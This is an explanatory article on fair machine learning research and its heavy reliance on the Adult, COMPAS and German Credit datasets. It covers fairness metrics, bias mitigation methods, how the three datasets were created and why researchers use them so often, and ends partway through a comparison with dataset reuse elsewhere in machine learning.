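# The concentration of fair machine learning research on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

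## How fairness methods are tested

Fair machine learning is a branch of computer science that studies how prediction models treat different groups of people, and how to change a model that treats some groups worse. It typically deals with decisions about loans, jobs, bail and school places. The field is young. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 papers on ways to make such models fairer, with fewer than ten from each year between 2009 and 2016 and 46 from 2018.

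Nearly all of those papers include an experiment, usually on public data, and three datasets appear far more often than the rest. Adult holds records of nearly 50,000 people from a 1994 US government survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset, which covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were scored in 2013 and 2014 by a risk tool called COMPAS. The task is to predict who will be arrested again within two years. German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to tell good credit from bad.

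### A prediction task with groups in it

All three datasets are tabular, with one row per person. Most columns are features, such as age, occupation or number of earlier offences. One column is the target variable, the outcome that the model learns to predict. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses *X* for the features, *Y* for the target and *Ŷ* for the model's prediction. Usually *Y* and *Ŷ* are either 0 or 1, and the model "selects" a person when *Ŷ* = 1. Selection is not always favourable, because the value 1 may stand for repayment or for default in a loan dataset, and it normally stands for a new arrest in COMPAS.

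A fairness experiment needs one more column, *A*, for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the law prohibits discrimination. Without it, researchers cannot compute how differently the model treats two groups. The attributes that a dataset records therefore limit what researchers can test on it, as Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) point out in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. Deleting the column and training on the others is not a good way to prevent discrimination, because the remaining features often reveal the attribute.

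The data should also come from real life, though 54 of the papers that Hort and colleagues collected generated artificial data. The most copied procedure generates 4,000 outcomes, draws two features for each from bell curves, and assigns the protected attribute by a weighted coin toss. Such data is useful for checking that a method behaves as its inventor expects, but the inventor also chooses the unfairness that the method removes. Real records at least rule that out. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) take the basic merit of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit to be that they come from human processes, record protected attributes, and contain groups with different base rates.

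A base rate is the share of a group that has the positive outcome in the data. If two groups have the same base rate, a perfectly accurate model selects both equally often, so there is little conflict between accuracy and equal treatment to study. When the base rates differ, the two goals conflict, and how severe the conflict looks depends on the measure used.

### Two measures of a fairness gap

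The simpler measure is the demographic parity difference. It compares selection rates, that is, the share of each group that receives a positive prediction:

$$\text{demographic parity difference} = \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

The second measure takes the true outcomes into account. A group's true positive rate (TPR) is the share selected among its members with *Y* = 1, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share selected among its members with *Y* = 0. A model satisfies equalized odds when both rates are the same in every group. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn reduces the two comparisons to one number by taking the larger gap:

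$$\text{equalized odds difference} = \max(\text{gap in TPR},\ \text{gap in FPR})$$

Suppose a model makes predictions for two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the positive outcome | 50 | 20 |
| People the model selects | 45 | 15 |
| True positives | 40 | 12 |
| False positives | 5 | 3 |
| Selection rate | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
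| False positive rate | 5/50 = 0.10 | 3/80 ≈ 0.04 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The demographic parity difference is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. The gap in true positive rates is 0.20 and the gap in false positive rates about 0.06, so the equalized odds difference is 0.20.

A perfect model would select exactly the 50 people in group A and the 20 in group B who have the positive outcome. Its equalized odds difference would be zero, but its demographic parity difference would still be 0.30. Hardt and colleagues made this one of their main objections to demographic parity, since it rules out a predictor that is never wrong. If both groups must have the same selection rate, anywhere between 20% and 50%, even the best possible model makes 30 mistakes among the 200 people, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Hardt and colleagues also objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully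 in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each.

Equalized odds, however, assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide for users of the toolkit, suggests demographic parity for data known to contain biases, and warns that equalized odds means little if the target variable poorly measures what it stands for. The appropriate measure therefore depends on how far one trusts the labels, which no calculation on the dataset can establish.

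A useful model also cannot satisfy both measures when base rates differ. If the two groups in the example had identical true and false positive rates, the gap between their selection rates would be 0.30 × (TPR − FPR). This is zero only if the model selects people with the positive outcome at the same rate as everyone else, which means its selections are unrelated to the outcome. Reporting a single measure can hide this trade-off, and Hort and colleagues found that 45% of papers used only one. They counted 109 different fairness metrics across the whole collection.

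Papers can calculate a metric differently even when they use the same name for it, so comparing their results requires checking the formulas. Hort and colleagues' formula for equalized odds adds the two gaps, which gives about 0.26 in the example instead of 0.20. *FairBalance* (2021) averages them, which gives 0.13, and separately reports the true positive gap as equal opportunity difference. If group A has the higher true positive rate and group B the higher false positive rate, the gaps have opposite signs and can cancel when added or averaged.

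Comparing accuracy between groups is no substitute for any of this. In the table, the model is more accurate for group B even though it misses 40% of that group's positive cases, because most people in group B are negative and the model mostly predicts that they are. The same pattern appears in Adult. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, report that a standard logistic regression (a simple statistical model) reaches about 85% accuracy on Adult overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost everyone in those two groups falls below the $50,000 line.

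### Changing the data, the training or the predictions

A bias mitigation method is a procedure for reducing a fairness gap, and researchers classify these methods by the stage at which they act.

Pre-processing methods change the training data before the model learns from it. Reweighing, an early and still common example, gives each person a weight that depends on their group and outcome. With the proportions in the table, each of the 20 positive cases in group B would count as 1.75 people and each of the 50 in group A as 0.7. The negative cases would also be reweighted, giving both groups a base rate of 35%.

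In-processing methods change the training itself, most simply by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. In-processing is the largest family, with 212 of the 341 papers, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing (some papers combine several).

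Post-processing methods adjust a trained model's predictions without changing the model, often by applying a different cutoff score to each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the adjustment that achieves equalized odds with the fewest errors. Applied to the yes-or-no predictions in the table, their procedure randomly withdraws about 23% of the selections in group A and randomly selects about 4% of the rejected people in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of about 0.62 and a false positive rate of about 0.08. The equalized odds difference is zero and the demographic parity difference falls to 0.16, but overall accuracy falls from 87% to about 82%. The true positive rates become equal almost entirely because group A's falls from 0.80, while group B's rises by less than two percentage points. A model that outputs scores usually allows a better trade-off, because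 the method can move the cutoffs instead of changing decisions at random.

The choice of method often depends on what the user can access. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) recommends pre-processing for people who have the training data but not necessarily the model, and in-processing for those who have the model. Post-processing requires neither, so it suits a company that buys its predictions from a vendor. However, post-processing with group-specific cutoffs requires knowing each person's protected attribute when the decision is made.

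### The standard experiment

To test a method, researchers first divide the dataset at random into a training set and a test set. They train a baseline model on the training set without regard to fairness. Then they apply the mitigation method and compare both versions on the test set, which neither was trained on. A method succeeds if it shrinks the fairness gap without losing much accuracy.

*Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) describes a typical set-up. The researchers use 70% of the rows for training and 30% for testing, and apply the pre-processing methods only to the training rows. They repeat the experiment ten times with new random splits, so that no result depends on a single split, and use a significance test to check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

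Many papers do not fully describe their experiments. Of the 324 papers with experiments in Hort and colleagues' collection, 232 state how they split the data and only 143 state how many times they repeated the run. About 70% test their method on only one type of model, most often logistic regression.

Small technical settings can also change the results. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran the standard experiment with three ordinary models and Fairlearn's post-processing method, and got different results from otherwise identical runs. The method drew its own random numbers when it applied the cutoffs, and the results became stable only once Narla fixed that source of randomness as well.

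### What a shared dataset can and cannot show

A benchmark dataset is a public dataset on which many papers test their methods so that results can be compared. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces the idea to a few rules: the data is split, people can use the training set however they like, and models are ranked on the test set. Across machine learning, the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

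Shared datasets make it easy to compare methods. If two methods are tested on the same rows with the same target, the difference in their scores should come from the methods. That holds only if researchers also prepare the data in the same way, and often they have not. *FFB* (2023), a common test bed for in-processing methods, exists partly because earlier papers had cleaned and split their data differently and so reached diverging results. Of the papers that propose a pre-processing method, 44% test it against no other mitigation method, as do 36% for in-processing and 31% for post-processing. Fabris and colleagues add that they know of no fairness dataset used to track progress over the years, as benchmarks are in other parts of machine learning, probably because the field has no single agreed measure for ranking methods.

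A good score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test rows come from the same place, years and collection procedure as the training rows. An experiment on German Credit can show that one method beats another on loans from one German bank in the 1970s, but only other data can show whether the same ranking would hold for another lender. Errors in the labels also go undetected, because they affect both the training set and the test set. COMPAS, for example, records new arrests rather than new crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a model can have an equalized odds difference of zero on this dataset and still be unfair when its predictions are compared with actual new crimes.

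Researchers who know about these problems may still have a reason to use the familiar datasets. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between fairness criteria, acknowledges that COMPAS has no reliable ground truth. It reports results on COMPAS anyway, strictly as a technical comparison, because the earlier method it improves on used that dataset.

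## How three datasets were made and became the default, 1994 to 2020

Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were all made for purposes other than fairness research. German Credit came out of a bank's attempt to automate its lending decisions. Two data-mining specialists prepared Adult as a large dataset for comparing learning algorithms, and four journalists assembled the COMPAS dataset to check a commercial risk tool for racial bias. Fairness researchers found the files online and used them to test bias mitigation methods.

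| | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 1973–1975 | March 1994 | 2013–2016 |
| Compiled by | A regional bank, probably Hypo Bank | Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, Silicon Graphics | Four ProPublica journalists |
| Original purpose | Automating credit decisions | Comparing learning algorithms | Auditing a risk tool |
| Rows | 1,000 | 48,842 | 7,214, or 6,172 after ProPublica's usual filters |
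| Columns besides the target | 20 | 14 | About 50 |
| Target | Borrower paid every instalment on time | Income above $50,000 | New arrest within two years |
| Public since | November 1994 | Spring 1996 | May 2016 |

### A bank's loans from the 1970s

German Credit became public on 16 November 1994 through the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free online archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. The repository's page, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), lists Hans Hofmann, then at the University of Hamburg, as the dataset's creator.

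The loans are two decades older, and Walter Häußler studied them before Hofmann did. Fabris and colleagues trace the data to Häußler's doctoral thesis, which used it in the late 1970s to study automated credit decisions. The thesis describes the source as a regional bank in southern Germany. Fabris and colleagues think the lender was most likely Hypo Bank, because it fits that description and Häußler worked there. How the data got from there to Irvine is partly guesswork. Hofmann presumably gave it to StatLog, a European project that compared classification algorithms, and someone at Strathclyde University, which had prepared an all-numeric version, then passed the data to UCI.

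The website Fairness Measures, in *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination*, instead attributes the records to SCHUFA, a German credit rating agency. Because of the thesis, the bank is the better-supported source, but the UCI page gave no background that would settle the question. A corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), later supplied some background and fixed severe errors in how the data were coded.

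Bank clerks had already approved all 1,000 borrowers in German Credit, so the data contains no rejected applicants. Whoever drew the sample also included far more bad loans than a random sample of the bank's loans would have contained, 300 of the 1,000. Any loan not repaid entirely on time counts as bad, whether the borrower made one late payment or defaulted.

The UCI notes also include an instruction to count accepting a bad customer as a cost of 5 and rejecting a good one as a cost of 1. With those costs, a lender should refuse anyone whose chance of turning out bad is above one in six. Approving all 1,000 borrowers would be 70% accurate and cost 1,500, whereas refusing all of them would be 30% accurate and cost 700. Fairness researchers who judge models on German Credit by plain accuracy therefore depart from the dataset's instructions and can choose the model with the higher cost.

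### A census extract for comparing algorithms

Adult comes from the Current Population Survey, which the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics run together. Trained interviewers questioned people for it at home or by phone in March 1994. Barry Becker, who worked at the computer company Silicon Graphics, later extracted "reasonably clean records" from the responses. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) reproduces the four requirements: a person had to be over 16, have an income above $100, work at least one hour a week, and meet a condition on the weight that the Census Bureau's statisticians gave each respondent. Becker and Kohavi also reduced income to a yes-or-no target, whether a person earned more than $50,000, and that cutoff later drew criticism.

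In *Scaling up the accuracy of Naive-Bayes classifiers* (1996), Kohavi studied how well Naive Bayes performs on larger databases, a problem unrelated to discrimination. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats features as independent of one another within each class. It had done surprisingly well in earlier studies, but most of them used small databases. Kohavi showed that on some larger databases, its accuracy improved less than that of decision trees as the amount of data grew. The paper proposed a hybrid, NBTree, which splits the data as a decision tree does and then fits a separate Naive Bayes classifier in each final branch.

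The notes that came with Adult cite this paper. A copy of the notes survives at the University of Toronto as *The Adult dataset*, and it describes the data as a "Hard domain with a nice number of records." The notes also list error rates for sixteen algorithms, ranging from 14.05% to 21.42%. NBTree was second best at 14.10%, and a seventeenth program crashed. Predicting that nobody in the file earns more than $50,000 would be wrong 23.93% of the time, because that is the share of people who do. The best algorithm made about two-fifths fewer errors than that.

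Adult was a benchmark from the start, with a fixed split of 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. But models were scored only on accuracy, and sex and race were just two of the 14 features. Fabris and colleagues think Adult probably became popular in machine learning generally because it was an early, public and interesting dataset drawn from real life. Fairness researchers could adopt it because it happened to record protected attributes.

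### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), sold it to courts and other agencies. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's journalists chose the county because it is large and Florida has strong open-records laws.

The journalists requested public records from the sheriff's office and received the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They dropped assessments made at parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people. They then looked up each person's criminal record on the county clerk's website by name and date of birth, and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. The main file for studying re-arrest covers the 7,214 people they could follow for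 two years. Both the two-year window and the definition of recidivism follow those of Northpointe, the tool's maker.

ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS as *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) on 23 May 2016, with a subtitle describing the software as "biased against blacks". The article linked to the full data, and ProPublica also released its data-cleaning code, which removes, for instance, people whose arrest or charge date is more than 30 days from their COMPAS assessment. Many later researchers reused these filters, which is why the figure of 6,172 defendants appears so often.

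A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), set out the method. The scores correctly predicted recidivism 61% of the time, but violent recidivism only 20%. The charge of racial bias rested on differences in error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, against 28% of Black defendants. By these error rates, the tool was far from satisfying equalized odds (see the previous section).

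Northpointe rejected the analysis and applied a different test. It argued that a high score meant about the same thing for everyone, because Black and white defendants with that score were rearrested at similar rates. Outside researchers also called ProPublica's statistics faulty. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe would not share its own calculations, which it called proprietary. It did disclose that the tool uses 137 questions, answered by defendants or from their criminal records.

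Both sides' figures can be correct because the base rates differ. In the previous section's example of two groups of 100 people, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B have the positive outcome, which here means a new arrest. Suppose that in each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who are arrested again, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
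| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

This tool treats the groups alike by Northpointe's standard but not by ProPublica's, because it is four times as likely to flag an innocent member of group A as an innocent member of the other group. When base rates differ, no useful tool that ever flags someone wrongly can equalise the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the share of flags that are right. Which of these to give up depends on what fairness requires, and researchers cannot settle that by reanalysing the Broward County data.

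The argument made COMPAS the dataset that the public associated with algorithmic fairness, a role Adult and German Credit never had. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), calls ProPublica's investigation "ground-breaking" and says it helped propel research into algorithmic fairness. ProPublica needed the COMPAS scores because it was auditing them, but papers that test a mitigation method usually train a new model, which requires only the defendants' features and outcomes. The data lacks several factors that the real tool considers, such as a scale for drug problems, so it is less complete for this purpose than it looks.

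### How fairness researchers took them up

Research on fairness in prediction models began in the late 2000s under the name "discrimination-aware data mining". Fabris and colleagues name two influential works from that period, by Pedreschi and colleagues (2008) and Calders and colleagues (2009), as probable sources of the datasets' later popularity. These works can explain only the popularity of Adult and German Credit, because the COMPAS dataset did not yet exist. For COMPAS, Fabris and colleagues point to ProPublica's article.

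Fabris and colleagues list the fairness papers in their survey that used German Credit. Feldman and colleagues, who proposed a way of altering features so that they reveal less about group membership, used it in 2015. Louizos and colleagues used it in 2016 and Donini and colleagues in 2018, and Friedler and colleagues included it in a comparison of methods in 2019. By 2021 researchers had used the same 1,000 loans for 14 kinds of fairness task, only a few of which have much to do with deciding whether to lend. The 14 include ranking people, learning from data with few labels, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

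When Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds in an influential 2016 paper, they illustrated it with FICO credit scores instead of any of the three datasets. The scores came from a Federal Reserve report to Congress, which had analysed 301,536 scores from 2003. The data was free to download, recorded race, and described a real lending problem, yet Fabris and colleagues list only six papers that used it, including the original. This is probably because it contains no records of individual people. It gives the distribution of scores in each racial group, which is enough for choosing cutoffs but useless for training a model on features. Appearing in a famous paper evidently did not make a dataset standard unless other researchers could run their own methods on it.

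Software then made the familiar datasets even easier to use. AIF360, which dates from 2018, and Fairlearn are open-source toolkits that come with datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) count eight datasets in AIF360 and six in Fairlearn. They describe the datasets in such toolkits as a few illustrative examples, often treated as an afterthought to the methods.

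A smaller toolkit, Responsibly, includes COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and the FICO scores, which its documentation page, *Datasets*, lists as "common benchmark datasets from fairness research". One short command loads 6,172 rows of COMPAS data, already cleaned and with race and sex marked as the sensitive attributes. The cleaning follows either each dataset's manual or what others did in the literature. Users can therefore adopt earlier researchers' decisions without examining them. RDocumentation's *german.credit* page shows that German Credit also comes with fairml, a package for the R programming language.

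Toolkits do not explain how the datasets first became popular. The Responsibly toolkit included them because they were already common. But toolkits did make them easier to use. In 2019, a newcomer could try a mitigation method on COMPAS and have results within minutes, but still had to find, clean and understand any dataset outside the package.

### Why these three

The three datasets became the default partly because anyone can download them without paying or applying for access. They also record attributes that fairness research needs. All three include age, and Adult and COMPAS also include sex and race. German Credit has a column that combines sex with marital status, and researchers long believed, wrongly, that they could recover sex from it. Base rates differ between the groups, so a mitigation method has a disparity to reduce. The files are also small. The original German Credit file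 takes up 78 kilobytes and Adult less than six megabytes, so an ordinary computer can quickly repeat an experiment with ten random splits.

Other datasets had these practical merits too. Communities and Crime, a dataset about US localities, has been on UCI since 2009, and records of American law students go back to 1998. Both appear in the collection of 44 tabular datasets that Simson and colleagues assembled for fairness research. The practical merits explain why researchers could use Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but not why they kept choosing them over the alternatives.

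Why the three datasets became standard is a matter of inference. Fabris and colleagues suggest that they "probably" did so because seminal papers and one very influential article used them, and that researchers then had clear incentives to keep using them. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes those incentives in more detail.

In Bao and colleagues' account, a prominent paper tests its method on a dataset, and later papers repeat the experiment to show that they do better. The dataset then becomes the expected test for that problem. Leaving it out becomes "a dangerous gamble", since reviewers may reject a paper that lacks the established comparison. Even researchers who know that an experiment is flawed have a reason to repeat it, and each new paper that does so adds to the pressure on later researchers.

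Conference schedules make this worse. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where authors sometimes have less than a week to answer reviewers' criticisms. If a reviewer asks for results on another dataset, the authors will use one that is free, describes people and labels their demographic groups. Getting other criminal justice data often means applying months in advance, and researchers may need years to build relationships with the agencies that hold it. ProPublica had already done that sort of work for Broward County and offered the resulting data for free.

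This description of academic life is persuasive, but Bao and colleagues don't support it with counts of reviews or rejections. Some evidence fits it. *Beyond Incompatibility*, for example, reports results on COMPAS to allow comparison with an earlier method. Fabris and colleagues also found seven papers that used an artificial dataset published by Zafar and colleagues in 2017, which made it the tenth most used dataset in their survey. It describes no real people, and any competent researcher could generate a substitute in an afternoon, so the wish to match earlier experiments is by far the best explanation for its reuse.

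However, Hort and colleagues found that a large share of papers do not test their method against a rival, as nearly all would if reviewers strictly demanded comparison with earlier work. Perhaps reviewers accept a familiar dataset and seldom insist on a familiar competing method. Researchers may also choose these datasets mostly out of habit and convenience, and fear of rejection may matter less than Bao and colleagues believe. The repeated use of the datasets is well documented, but the reasons for it are so far plausible inferences, and telling them apart would take review reports or interviews with researchers.

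### The case for a common test, and the reply

A common test makes methods comparable. It also takes few resources to use, which matters to students and small groups that could never negotiate access to a court's records.

Fabris and colleagues add that readers can take the use of Adult or COMPAS as a sign that a paper's authors know the field's usual practice and that "the data was not made up to fit the algorithm". Someone who has invented a method can nearly always find or generate a dataset on which it performs well. A fixed set of tests, chosen by other people for other reasons, limits that freedom. It even helps here that nobody designed the three datasets with mitigation methods in mind.

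Using the same three datasets limits researchers' choices less than it seems to, because they can still choose among many combinations of dataset, protected attribute and fairness metric, with several attributes and dozens of metrics available. A method's inventor can also adjust it until it does well on the familiar data, which may amount to fitting the algorithm to those datasets.

Bao and colleagues make the more basic objection that a comparison is informative only if the task represents something people care about, and they doubt that COMPAS does when researchers take it out of its setting. Re-arrest is not the same as re-offending, judges are often free to ignore a risk score, and a fairer prediction need not produce a fairer decision. Outperforming other methods on COMPAS therefore does not imply that a court should use the method. Fabris and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about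 all three datasets, and advise scepticism towards any broad claim about the real world based on them.

Bao and colleagues also describe mistakes that come from using the data only to compare methods. Some experiments treat a prediction of high risk as the preferred outcome for a defendant, only because "high risk" is labelled 1 in the dataset. An equal opportunity method built this way would try to distribute a harm equally across groups, and its benchmark score would still look good. One of the team had noticed this mistake several times while reviewing papers for leading conferences. Other papers treat being granted bail as the favourable decision, although many defendants cannot afford bail and stay in jail.

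They propose that researchers stop using criminal justice data as a generic example. They want researchers who study courts to work with people who know them, and reviewers to accept well-designed simulations from everyone else. This conflicts with the argument about made-up data. But the correct labels are known in a simulation, so a researcher can check whether a method that looks fair on distorted labels is also fair on the correct ones, which is impossible with COMPAS. Simulations therefore seem better for a paper that makes a purely mathematical point, but they are a poor choice for one that claims to help real borrowers or defendants, because they cannot show that their assumptions hold in the real world.

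Fabris and colleagues instead suggest choosing a dataset that suits the problem, and they documented more than 200 to make the search easier. This makes new results somewhat harder to compare with earlier papers, which will have none on the new data. Researchers can run the older methods on it themselves, but that takes the time and effort that a ready-made benchmark saves.

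## How concentrated dataset use was, 2014 to 2021

Fabris and colleagues documented more than 200 datasets as possible alternatives and also counted how often fairness researchers had used each one. They went through the proceedings of two conferences on the fairness and ethics of computing (FAccT and AIES) and five large conferences on machine learning, data mining and computer vision (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, KDD and CVPR). They added more than twenty workshops listed by the organisers of FAccT. The survey begins in 2014, the year of the first workshop on fairness in machine learning, and ends in June 2021, before that year's NeurIPS, ICML and KDD.

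### How the survey chose its papers

Fabris and colleagues found the fairness papers by searching titles for seven strings: "fair", "bias", "discriminat", "equal", "equit", "disparate" and "parit", which occurs in both "parity" and "disparities". Two of the researchers then inspected the results and kept 558 articles, removing those that used these words in another sense, such as work on correcting selection bias purely to improve accuracy.

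The survey counted a dataset if an article trained or tested an algorithm on it, or examined the dataset itself in depth. It left out artificial datasets that appeared in only one article, sources that supplied only a minor background figure, and a few datasets with too little information to describe. The final list has 226 datasets, including text and image collections as well as tables. The team also contacted people who had made or knew the datasets, and 79 of them gave feedback on the descriptions.

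Manual screening removes papers that the keywords caught by mistake, but it cannot recover papers that the keywords missed. *Multicalibration* (2018), an ICML paper on making predictions reliable within many subgroups, has none of the seven strings in its title. The choice of conferences matters more. Hort and colleagues, who searched much more widely for their survey of bias mitigation, found 18 papers at AAAI, an AI conference that Fabris and colleagues did not cover, and 68 available only as preprints. Journals are missing too. More papers on mitigation methods would probably have added to Adult's total, while medical and legal journals would probably have added datasets from their own fields, so it is hard to say whether the omissions make dataset use look more or less concentrated than it was.

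### What the counts mean

Nine datasets appear in ten or more of the 558 articles. The table lists them next to the counts from Hort and colleagues, which cover 324 papers with experiments.

| Dataset | Contents | Fabris and colleagues, articles | Hort and colleagues, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US incomes | 118 (21%) | 249 (77%) |
| COMPAS | Florida defendants | 81 (15%) | 166 (51%) |
| German Credit | German bank loans | 35 (6%) | 97 (30%) |
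| Communities and Crime | Crime rates in US localities | 26 (5%) | 42 (13%) |
| Bank Marketing | Portuguese bank customers | 19 (3%) | 38 (12%) |
| Law School | US law students | 17 (3%) | 33 (10%) |
| CelebA | Photographs of faces | 16 (3%) | not tabular |
| MovieLens | Film ratings | 14 (3%) | outside the survey |
| Credit Card Default | Taiwanese cardholders | 11 (2%) | 24 (7%) |

Adult's 21% share of the 558 articles understates its share of experiments, because some of the articles run no experiment on data. Many of the rest deal with images, language or rankings, for which a table of incomes is of little use. When Simson and colleagues applied the same selection criteria but kept only papers on tabular classification, Adult appeared in 84 of 142, or 59%.

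Adult, COMPAS and German Credit account for 234 of the 337 usages of the nine most popular datasets, or 69%. Their share of usages across all 226 datasets is smaller, between 19% and 42%. The range is wide because the total number of usages is known only to be between 560 and 1,250, based on the tenth most popular dataset appearing in seven articles and over 100 datasets appearing in only one.

Many datasets were used only once, partly because some of them are private and nobody else could have used them. A shortage of newer data is a less convincing explanation, since most of the 226 datasets were released or updated after 2015. Researchers kept producing and finding datasets, but mostly did not use the ones others had produced or found.

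The concentration was also much stronger in some parts of the field than in others. Fabris and colleagues list the three most used datasets for each of 25 tasks. At least one of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit appears for eight of those tasks, including clustering, the detection of unusual cases and classification, which is by far the most common task. None of them appears for machine translation, speech recognition or drawing electoral districts, which need data of a particular kind. The survey also covers 13 complications that can arise in many tasks, such as missing protected attributes or noisy labels, and at least one of the three is among the leading datasets for eight of them. Researchers could evidently choose a dataset to suit an unusual task, but returned to the familiar ones when what they were introducing was a new method.

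### Why the survey of mitigation methods gives higher shares

Hort and colleagues started with 100 papers from four earlier surveys, then searched six online repositories in October 2021 and again in July 2022. They also followed the references in the papers they found and asked the authors to check the descriptions of their work, which added 32 papers. They included only papers that dealt with both human bias and classification on tabular data.

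Adult's share is 77% in this survey mainly because the percentages exclude purely theoretical papers and papers on images or text alone. Adult and COMPAS are most convenient for the type of research that remains. Finding papers by following references may raise the share a little further, because papers that cite one another often repeat one another's experiments.

Apart from their difference in scope, the two surveys agree closely. They rank the seven tabular datasets they share in the same order, and COMPAS has 69% as many usages as Adult in one survey and 67% in the other. The surveys are not fully independent, since 90 of the papers Hort and colleagues reviewed come from NeurIPS, ICML, FAccT and AIES, and many of those will be in both collections. But the great majority come from elsewhere, so the pattern is not limited to those four conferences.

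Hort and colleagues found 81 datasets, excluding artificial ones, of which 48 appear in only one paper and 11 in two. Their counts add up to 823 usages. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit account for 512 of these, or 62%, while the 48 datasets that appear in only one paper account for 6%.

Papers used an average of 2.7 datasets, counting artificial data. The most common number was two, and 90% of papers used four or fewer. At least 91 papers must have used both Adult and COMPAS, because the totals for the two datasets add up to 91 more than the 324 papers. The two datasets cover different subjects, but both describe people in the United States.

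The survey's advice to researchers could strengthen this habit. Hort and colleagues recommend using three or more datasets, and say researchers who want a simple comparison with existing work should use at least Adult and COMPAS. They also report criticism of both datasets in the same passage.

### What the less popular datasets offered

In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) started instead from the datasets. They searched Google Scholar for public tabular datasets used in at least three fairness papers, considering only papers they judged important by citations and venue. They found 15, counting two versions of COMPAS and two of a dataset on Portuguese school pupils.

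The survey gives no percentages to compare with the others, because it doesn't define a fixed set of papers to calculate them from. It shows which datasets were used in at least a few papers. A dataset on students at Britain's Open University qualified with three, one of them by members of the survey team.

Eight of the 15 datasets come from the United States, six from Europe and one from Taiwan. The smallest describes 118 people. On average the datasets were about 20 years old, and the newest was seven. Switching from Adult to one of the others would therefore have done little to reduce researchers' reliance on old data from the United States and Europe.

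Le Quy and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on each dataset. On three of them (Taiwanese cardholders, American diabetes patients and Open University students), it predicted the same outcome for everyone. On the dataset of 118 people, it made no mistakes. The equalized odds difference, which adds the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, was zero on all four datasets, so a mitigation method could not reduce it. COMPAS had the largest difference of any dataset, at 0.65.

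COMPAS may have become popular partly because it reliably shows a large disparity, but these results depend heavily on the model. In the same experiment, the gap between men and women on Adult, the most popular dataset, was only 0.03, and the model's accuracy was 79%, well below the 85% that Barocas and colleagues report for a logistic regression. A better model might well have produced gaps on some of the other datasets too.

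### Whether fairness research is unusual

Researchers in other parts of machine learning also reuse the same datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured this with records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers from 2015 to 2020 and 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition.

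For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has *n* datasets, and dataset *i* has *xᵢ* usages, the formula is:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here *x̄* is the average number of usages. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The coefficient is 0 if all datasets are equally popular and 1 if every paper uses the same one. For example, four datasets with 2, 5, 8 and 25 usages have a corrected coefficient of 0.60.

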